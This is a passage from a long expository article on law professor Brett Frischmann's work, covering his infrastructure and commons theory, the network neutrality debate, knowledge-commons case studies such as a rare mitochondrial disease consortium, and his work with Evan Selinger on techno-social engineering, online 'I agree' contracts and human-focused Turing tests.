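# Brett Frischmann: from infrastructure and commons law to the effects of technology on people

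## From engineering to the law of infrastructure, 1995 to 2012

Brett Frischmann is an American law professor who writes about shared resources, intellectual property and how digital technology affects its users. Since August 2017 he has held an endowed chair in law, business and economics at Villanova University in Pennsylvania. Readers interested in artificial intelligence will probably come across him through his later work on how automated systems shape human behavior and what should count as consent when people deal with them. Before that work, he spent more than a decade studying why societies keep roads, lakes, ideas and the internet open to everyone, and when they should.

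Frischmann earned a bachelor's degree in astrophysics at Columbia University in 1995, a master's in earth resources engineering there in 1997, and a law degree at Georgetown in 2000. The dates come from his Federalist Society speaker page, which lists the master's as an MA. It is almost certainly an MS, as listed in Villanova University's announcement of his appointment and in *About Brett Frischmann*, his profile on the academic repository bepress. The profile also places the degree in Columbia's engineering school.

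After Georgetown he clerked for Judge Fred I. Parker of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit and worked as an associate at the Washington firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering. In 2002 he joined the law faculty of Loyola University Chicago, where he stayed until 2010 and developed the theory of infrastructure for which he first became known.

### A test for what to share

In the early 2000s, legal scholars argued over whether resources such as the internet and scientific research should be open to all or privately controlled. Defenders of private control could draw on a large body of economics. Their opponents talked of protecting "the commons," and many distrusted economics altogether. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who favored openness, had urged Americans in *The Future of Ideas* (2001) to decide which resources should be free and which controlled. Frischmann admired the book but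 thought it left unclear how to decide. In *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management* (2005), he tried to supply a test in the economists' own terms.

A commons is an arrangement in which a community shares a resource under rules, not just a resource without an owner. In the 2005 article, Frischmann uses the word for the rule that anyone in the community may use the resource, whoever they are and whatever they want it for. This rule doesn't depend on who owns the resource, since a private company can open a road to everyone and a government can close one. He admits that his usage will trouble property scholars, who normally reserve "open access" for things nobody owns and "commons" for things a group owns together and can keep outsiders from using.

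His candidates for this treatment are infrastructure, which he defines by three criteria that a resource must meet together:

1. People can use it non-rivally, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for the next.
2. Society wants it mainly because people need it as an input for producing something else.
3. It serves as an input to a wide range of goods and services, including private goods, public goods and goods that no market supplies.

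Roads, telephone networks and power grids meet the criteria, as do lakes, ideas and the internet. Most of them meet the first criterion only part of the time. A road falls between an idea, which is fully non-rival, and an apple, which is fully rival. An extra car doesn't affect other drivers late at night, but it slows everyone down at rush hour. Frischmann's remedies for congestion are familiar, such as adding lanes, charging for use, or restricting some uses. Keeping big trucks off the highway at rush hour might let every other vehicle travel freely, but truckers would bear the whole burden.

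The third criterion is the most important to the argument, and it depends on what people make with the resource. The apple is an example of a private good. Frischmann's example of a public good is a front-yard flower garden, which passersby can enjoy without using it up. His example of a nonmarket good is political discussion, which improves conditions even for people who take no part in it. Both produce spillovers, which are benefits or costs that fall on people who neither took part in an activity nor paid for it.

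Frischmann sorts infrastructure by these outputs. Commercial infrastructure, such as a cable television system, supports the production of private goods. Public infrastructure, such as basic research, supports the production of public goods, and social infrastructure, such as a lake, supports the production of nonmarket goods. The internet does all three, so he calls it mixed infrastructure.

### What users will pay, and what their use is worth

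Frischmann would leave purely commercial infrastructure to competitive markets and antitrust law. A manufacturer captures the value of its goods by selling them, so the amount it will pay for a road to its factory is a fair measure of what the road is worth. Willingness to pay is a poor measure when users produce spillovers, or benefits to other people. Users will pay for access only up to the benefit they get themselves, so the demand the network's owner faces leaves out the benefit to everyone else.

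An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose extra use of a network costs nothing, its owner charges everyone 5 for access, and two people are each considering starting a website.

| Site | Worth to its owner | Worth to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Community site | 2 | 15 | 17 |

The shopkeeper pays and goes online. The community site is worth only 2 to its owner, so it stays offline, and society loses 17. If the network had room for only one of them, a network owner selling to the highest bidder would choose the shop, although the community site is worth almost twice as much in total. Frischmann illustrates this by asking the reader to rank the uses of a resource twice, once by what users would pay and once by social value. The two rankings should nearly match for commercial infrastructure but may be quite different for public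 and social infrastructure.

Frischmann concedes that perfect price discrimination, in which the owner charges each customer the most that customer would pay, would remove some of the difficulty. The owner could charge the shop 8 and the community site 2, and both would go online. But if serving each site cost 3, the community site's payment of 2 would not cover it, and society would forgo a net gain of 14.

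Frischmann also distinguishes the problem from network effects, the tendency of a telephone or operating system to become more useful as more people adopt it. Users notice this and pay more for a bigger network, so its owner has a reason to care about network effects. But someone who never goes online and still benefits from a better-informed town pays the network owner nothing.

A government could subsidize the community site instead, but it would have to find the site, estimate the 15, and do the same for thousands of others, many of which nobody has thought of yet. Frischmann regards open access as a less precise tool that spares both the market and the government from having to "pick winners." He also worries that an owner who can design a network for particular uses will tend to favor those that already exist and pay. He thinks analysts understand the occasional huge success, such as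 email, but underrate the many small sites and projects whose spillovers add up.

The example also shows that equal terms can still be unaffordable. A uniform price of 5 keeps the community site out. The site can join only if the price is 2 or less, and then someone else may have to pay for building the network. Frischmann says he is analyzing demand, and he accepts that owners may sometimes need to exclude non-payers to recover their costs.

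A second weakness, which Frischmann acknowledges in a footnote, is that his claim about spillovers is very strong and needs empirical support. Economists had studied the payoff from the US highway system, but they mostly measured growth and productivity, which leave out the kinds of benefit the theory depends on. In a published reply, Lessig was nonetheless pleased to have an argument in the economists' language, and wrote that Frischmann "takes this debate beyond powerful intuitions." That seems fair, although nobody had measured the model's main quantity.

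### Spillovers and the fight over network neutrality

Frischmann next applied the argument to intellectual property. In *Spillovers*, Lemley and Frischmann (2007) argued that an inventor needs enough reward to make inventing worthwhile, and that society has no need to hand over the rest of the invention's value. If an invention costs 10 to develop and is worth 100 to the world (invented numbers again), the inventor needs somewhat more than 10. Economists since Harold Demsetz had treated property rights as a way to make people bear the costs and collect the benefits of what they do, which implied that patents and copyrights should be strengthened to reduce spillovers. Lemley and Frischmann replied that property rights capture benefits imperfectly anyway, and that they cause particular trouble when the buyer wants to build on the work, since the price the buyer can offer leaves out the buyer's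 own spillovers. In later work Frischmann asked which spillovers intellectual property law should bring back to their producer, which it should leave alone and which it should promote.

Frischmann posted the draft in 2006 and, in the blog post *Spillovers*, noted its relevance to network neutrality, then one of the most heated subjects in communications policy. Network neutrality rules limit a broadband company's freedom to block or favor particular content, applications and devices, or to charge their suppliers more for better delivery. In 2005, Frischmann had argued that both sides of the debate focused too narrowly on competition and innovation. He worried that the internet might change from a mixed infrastructure into a commercial one, built around delivering paid content to consumers. He claimed that the benefits of openness were significantly larger than participants in the debate recognized,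 but not that his theory settled the policy question.

The most developed economic case on the other side came from the law professor Christopher Yoo. Yoo (2006), in *Network Neutrality and the Economics of Congestion*, starts from the fact that one customer's heavy use can slow everyone else's connection. The textbook answer is to charge each user for the congestion he or she causes. But metering can cost more than it saves, and in that case a ban on a few data-hungry activities may be a sensible substitute, since it stops heavy users from shifting costs onto light ones. Yoo also doubted that anyone could predict which kind of network would turn out best. He therefore proposed "network diversity," under which regulators would let companies experiment until someone could show that a practice harmed competition. (The cable industry's trade association hired Yoo as a consultant on these issues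 after he had substantially finished the research, as he disclosed.)

In *Network Neutrality and the Economics of an Information Superhighway*, Frischmann and van Schewick (2007) replied that Yoo had looked closely at the congestion users cause but had hardly considered the benefits they create for others, which he assumed network owners were best placed to capture. They also argued that he had left out public infrastructure, the congestible resource they thought most comparable to the internet, and had relied on the Chicago School's account of vertical integration without adequately considering later literature.

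The reply is strongest on spillovers. Yoo's article considers only economic arguments and sets aside what neutrality might mean for democratic deliberation. Frischmann treats deliberation as an economic matter, because it is a nonmarket good whose value is not reflected in what users pay. The two agree about congestion, since the truck example in the 2005 article is itself a use restriction. They disagree about whether a company that restricts an application can know what it is giving up. Yoo's substitute for metering does little harm if the applications that generate the most traffic produce few spillovers, but it could do great harm if they produce many. That depends on facts about particular applications, which cannot be derived from either side's theory.

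Another objection is that networks are expensive, and a company has less reason to build one if it may not charge according to what each use is worth. Sidak and Teece (2010), in *Innovation Spillovers and the "Dirt Road" Fallacy*, made this objection to rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, had proposed in 2009. Writing with financial support from AT&T, they named the spillover theory as one of three main arguments for neutrality and rejected all three as implausible. They saw the dispute as fundamentally about how to finance broadband. Both senders and receivers of data were willing to contribute, they argued, and the FCC was about to forbid one of these sources of money. They suggested that a small company might want to buy faster delivery to compete with a giant that has its own servers. They also noted that the feared harms had not appeared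 in more than a decade, and cited two other scholars who could find only two incidents of misbehavior by providers.

That last point has less force against Frischmann than against others in the debate, because nobody files a complaint about a community site that never goes online. This also makes the loss hard to prove.

In a comment to the FCC, Frischmann supported a rule that would bar companies from discriminating by user or type of use but let them charge for the quantity of traffic or for using the network at busy times. Neutrality therefore does not have to let heavy users avoid paying for their extra traffic. He had also observed in 2005 that the public can pay for capacity where open access is worth having. The argument of *Spillovers* applies too, since a builder needs an adequate return but not the full value of everything people do on the network. These points do not show that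 the remaining revenue is enough to get the next network built, which will vary from case to case.

### The 2012 book

In 2012, after moving to Cardozo Law School in New York, Frischmann brought the argument together in *Infrastructure: The Social Value of Shared Resources*, published by Oxford University Press. The book keeps nearly the same criteria, but the resource now has to be non-rival only "for some appreciable range of demand," and the nonmarket goods are now called "social goods," which include things like the rule of law. The book also covers roads, telecommunications, ecosystems, ideas and intellectual property, and has several chapters on pricing, congestion and supply.

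The book's most searching reviewer was an ally, Yochai Benkler of Harvard, who had done much of the earlier work on open commons that Frischmann built on. In *Commons and Growth*, Benkler (2013) called the book an important contribution, above all for extending the study of commons well beyond the internet and copyright, but found two large problems with it.

One objection concerns supply. Frischmann opens the book by lamenting the state of American infrastructure and cites a call for $2.2 trillion of public investment. But he does not say whether the government should build a national fiber network, as Australia was doing, or leave it to cities or private firms. He explains why markets undervalue infrastructure and says much less about who should provide it. This is the investment objection again, but it is harder to dismiss because it comes from someone with no wish to defend the telephone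 companies.

Benkler also finds the category too broad. Roads and ideas work well when anyone may use them, but open access to fisheries was disastrous for various fish stocks. Most environmental resources survive because of quotas, licenses and local rules. Benkler argues that to count them as infrastructure, Frischmann has to define "commons" so loosely that it no longer means the open access that makes a highway work. He has a similar complaint about private firms. Frischmann suggests that companies often have business reasons to treat customers alike, but Benkler thinks a company that offers everyone the same price today and can change its mind tomorrow is just exercising its property rights.

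Poirier (2008) had made a similar complaint about the environment in *Natural Resources, Congestion, and the Feminist Future*, judging that the 2005 theory worked well for information and the internet but only in some respects beyond them. Together, the two critics suggest that the theory is most secure where use is closest to non-rival. Frischmann did not argue that all infrastructure should be a commons, and he acknowledged that environmental law mixes regulation with open use. Much of the inquiry into a particular resource therefore remains after it passes the three criteria.

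Benkler also thought the book should have given more space to its best argument, which is that nobody knows in advance what people will want to do with a road or a network, and a commons lets them try things without first negotiating with an owner. In return, they can't use control of the resource to capture the gains. This argument for openness depends more on uncertainty than on spillovers, and it applies even to commercial uses, which Frischmann had largely left to the market.

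### Future generations and the cultural environment

*Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann's 2018 book with the philosopher Evan Selinger, draws on two shorter pieces from his Loyola years. The earlier one is a 2005 essay, *Some Thoughts on Shortsightedness and Intergenerational Equity*. Frischmann returned to its theme after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that year. In the blog post *Infrastructure and Shortsightedness*, he argued that blaming the government was accurate but insufficient, because Americans as a society took the systems they depended on for granted and had been unwilling to think long term and make the sacrifices needed to build and maintain them. In a response, *More on Shortsightedness*, the law professor Mark McKenna explained this unwillingness by noting that the costs of such investment come now, while the benefits are vague and far off.

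This is close to the spillover problem, but extended over time, because people not yet born cannot bid for a levee. Frischmann makes the connection in passing in the infrastructure article, where he lists preservation for future generations among the things that society may value but markets will not measure.

The later piece, *Cultural Environmentalism and The Wealth of Networks* (Frischmann, 2007), reviews Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), a book about how cheap computing and communication allow people to produce information and culture together outside the market. Much of the review's opening is about the legal scholar James Boyle. Boyle had pointed out that duck hunters and bird-watchers had little sense of a common cause until a political movement gave them the idea of "the environment." He hoped the idea of a public domain could do the same for people fighting separate battles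 over genes, software and parody.

Frischmann liked the metaphor but thought it was unfinished, because scholars still lacked a good description of what the cultural environment is, how it changes, and how people "relate to, live within, and affect it." They also hadn't explained which values were at stake or how to trade one against another. He credited Benkler with filling many of these gaps by describing the growth of nonmarket production and defending it with liberal political theory, but he found the tradeoffs among Benkler's commitments hard to evaluate.

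The review shifts the emphasis from people using an external resource to make things, as in the infrastructure article, to people living inside a system that they also change. Frischmann closed by calling for more study of the core infrastructure that everyone shares, cultural practices, and the arrangements by which people pool and share knowledge. He took up the last topic with Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg, and their 2010 article on it has "the Cultural Environment" in its title.

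## Research on shared knowledge with Madison and Strandburg, from 2010

Michael Madison of the University of Pittsburgh and Katherine Strandburg of New York University are law professors who, like Frischmann, had written about intellectual property. In *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment*, Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2010) proposed a way to study, case by case, how communities share knowledge.

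Legal scholars usually started from the problem of free riders. Anyone can copy an invention or a song cheaply, so investors may hold back unless the state grants exclusive rights, such as patents and copyrights, or pays for the work. Madison and colleagues called this account "woefully inadequate as a descriptive matter," because it leaves out much of what people do together under their own rules. In 1917, for example, American aircraft makers pooled their patents with the government's help and licensed them to one another essentially royalty-free. Local newspapers shared reporting through the Associated Press because none of them could afford to cover every story. The Grateful Dead let fans trade concert recordings as long as the trading didn't interfere with the band's own sales.

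Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg also worried that enthusiasm for Linux and Wikipedia would lead people to treat "community production" as the next answer to every problem. They wanted evidence about when sharing works and what its drawbacks are.

Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg use "commons" more broadly than Frischmann did in his 2005 infrastructure article. For them it covers any institutionalized sharing among members of a community, including a patent pool that charges outsiders. They first used the term "constructed cultural commons" and later "knowledge commons."

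### What they took from Ostrom, and what they changed

The method comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009 for work on shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will each act in their own interest until they ruin it. Many readers concluded that only private property or the state could prevent this "tragedy of the commons." Ostrom and her colleagues found communities that had prevented it with their own rules, and others that had failed.

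Elinor Ostrom developed the Institutional Analysis and Development framework to compare how communities manage shared resources. In her terms, a framework lists things to look at, a theory picks out the factors that matter for a given question, and a model makes precise assumptions about a few of them. Madison and colleagues illustrate the framework with soccer leagues. The official rules are the same everywhere, but the players' relationships, the fields and the rules people actually play by differ between professionals and children. A researcher records these conditions, watches the games, and tries to work out why some leagues last for years and others fold.

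Knowledge doesn't fit this scheme neatly. A fishery's rules have to stop people from taking too many lobsters, but knowledge is non-rival, so overuse is rarely the problem. But someone has to write a news story before anyone can share it, so a knowledge commons needs rules for producing knowledge as well as using it.

This makes the parts of the analysis harder to separate. Ostrom could treat the biology of lobsters as given when she studied a particular fishery, but the members of a software project write the program they share, and what it becomes depends on who joins and whose contributions they accept. They also have to decide how far to let outsiders in, since extra users don't use up the program. Unlike a lake, an invention has no natural boundary, so lawyers have to define one in the claims of a patent.

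Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017) revised the framework in *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, adding that knowledge still depends on things that run out, such as time and money, and that people compete for the fame it brings. This mattered a great deal in one of their case studies.

### A rare disease consortium, step by step

In *The North American Mitochondrial Disease Consortium*, Strandburg and Frischmann (2017) studied a network of doctors at 17 clinics who research disorders of the mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce most of the body's energy. They interviewed 22 people, read internal documents and sat in on a half-day meeting in 2015. They also ran a survey, but its 19 responses were too few for statistical analysis.

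The framework begins with the background, which includes the legal and cultural setting and the status the resource would have without any special arrangement. A rare disease affects fewer than 200,000 people, so a single clinic seldom sees enough patients for a good study. Researchers who have patients may want to keep the data to themselves because their publications depend on it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funds the consortium and requires a long-term study of patients. Ethics and privacy rules limit what doctors may share.

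The consortium's shared resources include a registry of medical records and a repository of blood, skin and other tissue. The knowledge researchers gain from these can help any number of patients, but collecting the records and tissue takes money and doctors' time. The NIH grant for all the consortium's work was about $1.25 million a year.

The researcher then identifies the community, its goals and its history. In this study, the main members were the lead researchers at the clinics, with a leadership team at Columbia University. NIH officials and a patients' organization, the United Mitochondrial Disease Foundation, also took part. Some clinics have study coordinators, who enter much of the data but had little contact with the wider group. Everyone wanted better diagnosis and treatment, but they disagreed about how to achieve them. According to one interviewee, the foundation wanted 20,000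 patients in the registry, while the researchers preferred fewer patients with better records. Interviewees remembered a "fragmented" field with competing factions.

Researchers studying the rules look at what people do as well as what they have written down. The consortium required each clinic to enroll at least 15 patients in its first three years, and had dropped at least two that failed, but two others that had not reached 15 were still members in October 2015. Doctors could see their own patients' data immediately but needed approval from the consortium and an ethics board to use anyone else's. An executive committee formally made the big decisions, although some members thought the Columbia team still made them.

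The next step concerns the situations in which members have to work something out together, which Ostrom called "action arenas." Strandburg and Frischmann discuss eight, including a long struggle over diagnosis. The consortium had programmed its diagnostic criteria into the registry, and the software's results often differed from the doctors' diagnoses. Sometimes the criteria were too strict. In other cases, someone entering data left a box blank because they didn't realize that abnormal enzyme results counted as liver disease, and the software rejected a diagnosis that required liver disease. A consultant reviewed the discrepancies, and the consortium set up a permanent committee to keep revising the criteria. The members were willing to share patients' data but couldn't agree on which patients had which disease, so the problem was unrelated to free riding.

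Money was another arena, and here members did worry about free riding. The consortium paid clinics $50 for enrolling a patient, $200 once the record was complete enough for a diagnosis, and $50 for each yearly follow-up. Strandburg and Frischmann reasoned that if these incentives were strong, enrollment should have sped up after the $200 payment began in early 2013, but it kept rising at about the same pace. They suggest that the payments, which averaged only about $14,000 per clinic over more than four years, may not have covered the cost of the work.

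That test may understate the payment's effect, because the payment rewarded complete records more than new patients. The share of patients with sufficiently complete records rose from about half in August 2012 to nearly 90% in October 2015. Other changes could explain the improvement, such as monthly reports that let every clinic see how the others were doing.

Staffing looks more important. Clinics with their own study coordinator enrolled more than three times as many patients as those without one, and completed nearly twice as many of their scheduled follow-ups. The authors caution that clinics with coordinators may have had more patients to begin with.

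Finally, the researcher records benefits and costs, including those to outsiders. By October 2015 the registry had 844 patients, but the clinics had completed only a quarter of the scheduled follow-ups and had sent in tissue for about 13% of patients. *Mitochondrial diseases in North America*, a later analysis of the registry's data, covers 1,553 participants enrolled by the end of 2018.

Members also seemed to work together more. Before 2011, the average lead researcher had coauthored more than once with about two members at other institutions, compared with about six afterward. Strandburg and Frischmann call this a rough check. They had no comparison group of researchers outside the consortium, so some of the increase may have happened anyway.

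### The books

This study appeared in *Governing Medical Knowledge Commons* (2017), the second of four collections Frischmann has edited with his collaborators. The first, *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014), contains 11 case studies on subjects ranging from astronomical data to roller derby names. The medical volume has 15 more.

Madelyn Sanfilippo of the University of Illinois joined as an editor for the next two. Sanfilippo, Frischmann and Strandburg (2021) edited *Governing Privacy in Knowledge Commons*, which combines the framework with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to an employer. The book has nine new case studies, which show that personal information is often a key part of what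 a community shares, according to The Living Library's summary. The mitochondrial registry is an example of this.

Frischmann, Madison and Sanfilippo (2023) then edited *Governing Smart Cities as Knowledge Commons*, which applies the approach to cities that run services with sensors and software. Suppose a city uses cameras and an automated system to time its traffic lights. A researcher using the framework would find out who holds the footage, whether the police or the vendor may use it, who sets the system's priorities, and how a resident can challenge them. One difficulty is that drivers who pass a camera, unlike the doctors who joined the consortium, did not choose to take part and may have no say in the rules.

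Frischmann is also an editor of the Cambridge University Press series that includes the later books, but other scholars edited several of its volumes. Dekker and Kuchař (2021) edited one on markets, Sanfilippo and Ocepek (2025) one on misinformation, and Raymond, Shackelford and colleagues (2026) one on environmental knowledge. None of the books is mainly about AI or its training data.

Villanova University lists Frischmann as a lead investigator of the Workshop on Governing Knowledge Commons and an affiliated faculty member of the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University. Madison, Frischmann and colleagues (2022) argued in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* that the usual contrast between scarcity and abundance is too simple, because plentiful resources create their own governance problems.

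### Can the cases be compared?

The method's main difficulty is that very different cases may not add up to general knowledge. Six scholars, including Ostrom, responded to the 2010 article in the same journal. The law professor Lawrence Solum (2010) asked in *Questioning Cultural Commons* what a cultural commons is, what values justify it and whether it is feasible. If researchers can't say what counts as a case, it's hard to know what their findings apply to.

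In *Reply* (2010), Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg admitted that they had been slightly vague, "and deliberately so." They thought it was too early for a theory and didn't want a definition to rule out cases that might be instructive. They accepted that a framework tied to one discipline would make results easier to compare, but they wanted economists, historians and sociologists to be able to use the same evidence. They also said their argument so far rested more on intuition and anecdote than on rigorous comparison.

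After seven years and 26 case studies, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison wrote in *Governing Knowledge Commons: An Appraisal* that the subject was too diverse for firm conclusions or forceful policy advice. They did see recurring themes: communities often faced several obstacles besides free riding, and people cooperated for a mixture of reasons.

The first book suggested that trusted leaders often played a critical role, but the medical cases weakened this theme. In some of them, existing norms, formal rules or shared infrastructure seemed to serve the same purpose. The researchers changed their minds in response to new cases, which is a good sign for the method. The cases can't establish how often such arrangements succeed, because the researchers chose ones that interested them and did not draw a sample.

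Strandburg, Frischmann and Cui (2014), in *The Rare Disease Clinical Research Network as a Nested Commons*, had studied a consortium on urea cycle disorders, which is a useful comparison because it belongs to the same NIH program as the mitochondrial consortium. In 2015 the urea cycle consortium budgeted about $44,000 per clinic for its long-term study, compared with about $15,000 in the mitochondrial consortium, and it paid for part of a coordinator's time at every clinic. The contrast supports the idea that coordinators matter but doesn't settle it, because the urea cycle group also had private donations, a more cohesive community and diseases that are easier to diagnose.

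Frischmann, Madison and Strandburg's answer also depends on other scholars using the same questions. In *Governing knowledge commons in information science*, Uba and Sanfilippo (2025) reviewed publications in that field that cite the framework or related ideas. They found that some researchers engaged with the theory much more than others, and concluded that researchers often underused it.

### Hardin after fifty years

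Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, returned to Hardin's essay, whose argument Ostrom had set out to test. They judged the essay still important but found two conceptual mistakes in it. Hardin confused a resource with the way people govern it. A pasture is a piece of land, and what happens to it depends on the rules for using it. He also confused a commons with open access. A village that limits how many sheep each family may graze has a commons, and the limit already addresses the problem Hardin described.

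On the second point, Frischmann differs somewhat from Benkler, who had objected to the infrastructure book's loose use of "commons." The 2019 article follows Ostrom's view that limits on use often sustain a commons.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons, Revisited*, a popular article on the same subject, Frischmann called for a large, coordinated research effort to find out whether commons governance can scale. He wrote that there was no time for "a piecemeal approach." Size was already a worry in the mitochondrial consortium, which had 17 clinics. Some members often missed the monthly conference call because of scheduling conflicts, and one wondered how the calls could work at all if the group expanded.

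## How technology shapes people: the work with Evan Selinger, 2012 to 2020

Frischmann moved from Loyola to Yeshiva University's Cardozo Law School in New York in 2010, according to AbeBooks. He directed Cardozo's intellectual property and information law program from 2011 to 2016. Before becoming the first holder of his present chair on August 1, 2017, he was most recently Microsoft Visiting Professor at Princeton's center for information technology policy, according to Villanova University. He was also an affiliated scholar of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society and a trustee of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy.

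While at Cardozo, Frischmann began to write about how networked technology affects its users. In his infrastructure theory, users come to a road or a network with their own purposes, but in the newer work the network helps to form those purposes. His main collaborator was Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology.

### How the subject changed

In the acknowledgments of *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) write that the book took five years. They submitted it in the fall of 2017, so they must have started around 2012, when Frischmann's infrastructure book came out. They also list the earlier publications they draw on directly. Selinger's oldest are two columns from September 2012, one of them on whether leaving moral decisions to technology would diminish our humanity. Frischmann's first on this subject is a paper from September 2014. The list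 ends with his infrastructure book and the 2007 and 2005 pieces from his Loyola years.

In his 2014 paper *Human-focused Turing tests*, Frischmann proposed a method for detecting when technology dehumanizes people and used it to examine "nudging," the practice of arranging choices so that people tend to pick the better option without being forced. He closed with two true stories, one about fitness trackers that an elementary school handed out and the other about Facebook's experiment on whether emotions spread among its users. He regarded both as steps toward people becoming indistinguishable from machines, but thought neither had gone that far.

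In *Being Human in the Twenty First Century*, a set of slides from his Cardozo years, Frischmann asks whether the problem with the Facebook experiment was the lack of informed consent or the emotional manipulation itself, and later settles on the manipulation. He then asks whether people would use the same technology if Facebook let them choose the settings and "dial up some happiness!" The slides' title, with "21st" in figures, was also the working title of his book with Selinger. It appears in a 2016 episode of the Algocracy and Transhumanism Podcast and in the announcement of his 2017 appointment.

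Frischmann therefore acknowledges the infrastructure writings as a source. We can only infer why he changed subject. Selinger's columns came first, so part of the subject may have come from him, but Frischmann's 2007 review of Benkler had already moved in this direction. In an interview about the 2014 paper, Frischmann gave a general motive: people notice immediate harms from technology but often don't stop to assess subtle ones. Stanford CIS excerpts the interview in *Can Technology Turn Humans Into Machines?*

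### Small steps

Techno-social engineering is the use of technologies and social arrangements together to shape how people think, feel and act. Frischmann and Selinger consider it a constant of human history, and note that schools do it to every generation. They worry about how far it now reaches, and about its tendency to grow in small steps, which they call creep. A driver's license, for example, began as proof that someone could legally drive. It then became proof of age for buying alcohol, and later a form of identification for screening airline passengers.

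Oral Roberts University in Oklahoma supplied a fuller example. In 2016 the press reported that students there had to wear Fitbits for physical education, with the tracked activity worth up to 20% of the grade. Earlier students had written down their exercise by hand. Privacy objections faded, because the university had consent forms and was collecting much the same information as before. Frischmann and Selinger think this comparison leaves out what the journal asked of a student, who had to remember the run, decide whether to report 21 minutes as 20 or 25, and consider how the instructor would take it. The Fitbit asks for none of this. They even defend the chance to fudge the number, since deciding how to present yourself is part of learning to live with other people. (An instructor who has to grade the course may see it differently.)

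One of the authors encountered the same thing as a parent. A school district announced that a group of children would wear activity watches for nine days, including in bed and in the shower, and didn't mention opting out. The program was federally funded and had a sensible aim, reducing obesity. Most parents were pleased until the author wrote to the superintendent and called it "child surveillance." The book then describes a hypothetical proposal from the district a few years later to use sensors that read children's brain activity to check whether they are paying attention. Families used to the watches would find the proposal easier to accept.

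This is a slippery-slope argument. The economist Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge* with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, had dismissed such arguments as a phobia and wanted people to judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger reply that a slippery-slope argument can be good if it names a plausible mechanism that carries people from one step to the next. They think drivers who let a GPS device track them to get directions were more willing to accept apps that show friends where they are. That seems reasonable, but a plausible mechanism may still not operate, and for the brain sensors they have only the thought experiment.

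### Clicking "I agree"

Their most detailed case is the online contract. A company puts its terms on a separate page, usually long and in legal language, and puts an "I agree" button in front of whatever the visitor came for. Visitors can't negotiate, so reading the terms takes time and gains them nothing, and the sensible thing is to click. The click is usually binding, because courts look for outward signs of agreement and don't ask what the person had in mind. In 2002, however, a federal appeals court refused to hold users to terms that Netscape had placed below the visible part of a download page. Frischmann and Selinger argue that, in general, law and design have together produced a setting in which people respond to a button as a simple machine would, and in which doing anything else would be irrational.

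They compare this with the methods of Frederick Taylor, who studied factory workers' movements in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to make labor more efficient. They argue that web designers have done the same with visitors' time and attention. They admit that the evidence for this is thin. They found few published studies of how companies design contract pages, and relied on general work about web design and on informal conversations. Some of what they heard suggests a more mundane explanation, that contract pages were among the least interesting for designers to make and among the easiest to copy.

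An obvious objection is that people have always signed contracts without reading them. Frischmann and Selinger answer that someone taking out a mortgage at least thinks about the price. Online services often appear to be free, and what users give up, including their data, is described somewhere in the unread terms. Other people say they decided long ago to click and to rely on courts, journalists and the market to catch the worst abuses. Frischmann and Selinger doubt this, because people who say it can't recall when they made the decision, and a well-designed page may leave them with a false sense of having chosen. But people can follow a reasonable policy without remembering when they adopted it, so this reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

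The harm would remain even if every contract were fair, which Frischmann and Selinger assume for the sake of argument. Each click would then be harmless, but clicking without thought becomes a habit that people carry from websites to phones and to the smart television in the living room, which may have a microphone. They liken this to the tragedy of the commons, except that people wear out their own ability to deliberate and to relate to others instead of a pasture. The harm is a kind of spillover, although much of it falls on the person who clicks.

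The argument depends on whether habits formed by clicking "I agree" carry over into other decisions. Frischmann and Selinger say there is real cause for concern if the conditioning exists and spreads. They have no study showing that someone who clicks through a hundred contracts becomes less thoughtful about a job offer or a vote.

### Turing's test from the human side

Frischmann's method for investigating such effects comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides voice and appearance, so the judge can rely only on the conversation. Turing predicted that by 2000 a judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

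Frischmann calls the boundary between humans and machines the Turing line. Some AI researchers have treated it as a finish line for machines, but people can also approach it from the human side, and their surroundings can push them toward it. In 2014 a *New York Times* writer described a call to American Express in which he mistook the person who answered for a computer. The explanation given was that English was the worker's second language. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that a tightly scripted job also contributed.

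Their test has two steps. In the first, an observer tries to tell people apart from simple machines in a given setting and for a given ability, using a real experiment or a thought experiment. A simple machine follows its program and is fully predictable, so the progress of AI since 2018 doesn't change the comparison. The people taking part act normally, and the observer can be a computer. If the observer takes a person for a machine, the person has "passed," which Frischmann and Selinger compare to a yellow light. The second step is to judge whether the setting is harming the person. The light turns red if it is and green if it isn't.

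An incident at the Loebner competitions, which staged annual Turing tests, shows why the second step is necessary. Judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer three times. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. She was obviously thinking, so the mistake came mainly from the judges.

### Four ways to look like a machine

Frischmann and Selinger propose four tests. The first uses arithmetic problems of increasing difficulty. Simple machines answer quickly and correctly, while people get tired and make mistakes. A person who kept up with the machines would pass, but this would show only an unusual gift. In the second, everyone produces a random number every five seconds for ten minutes. People avoid repeating a number too soon or have favorites, whereas a computer puts a starting number through a formula. A person who used the computer's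 method would be unusual but just as human as anyone else.

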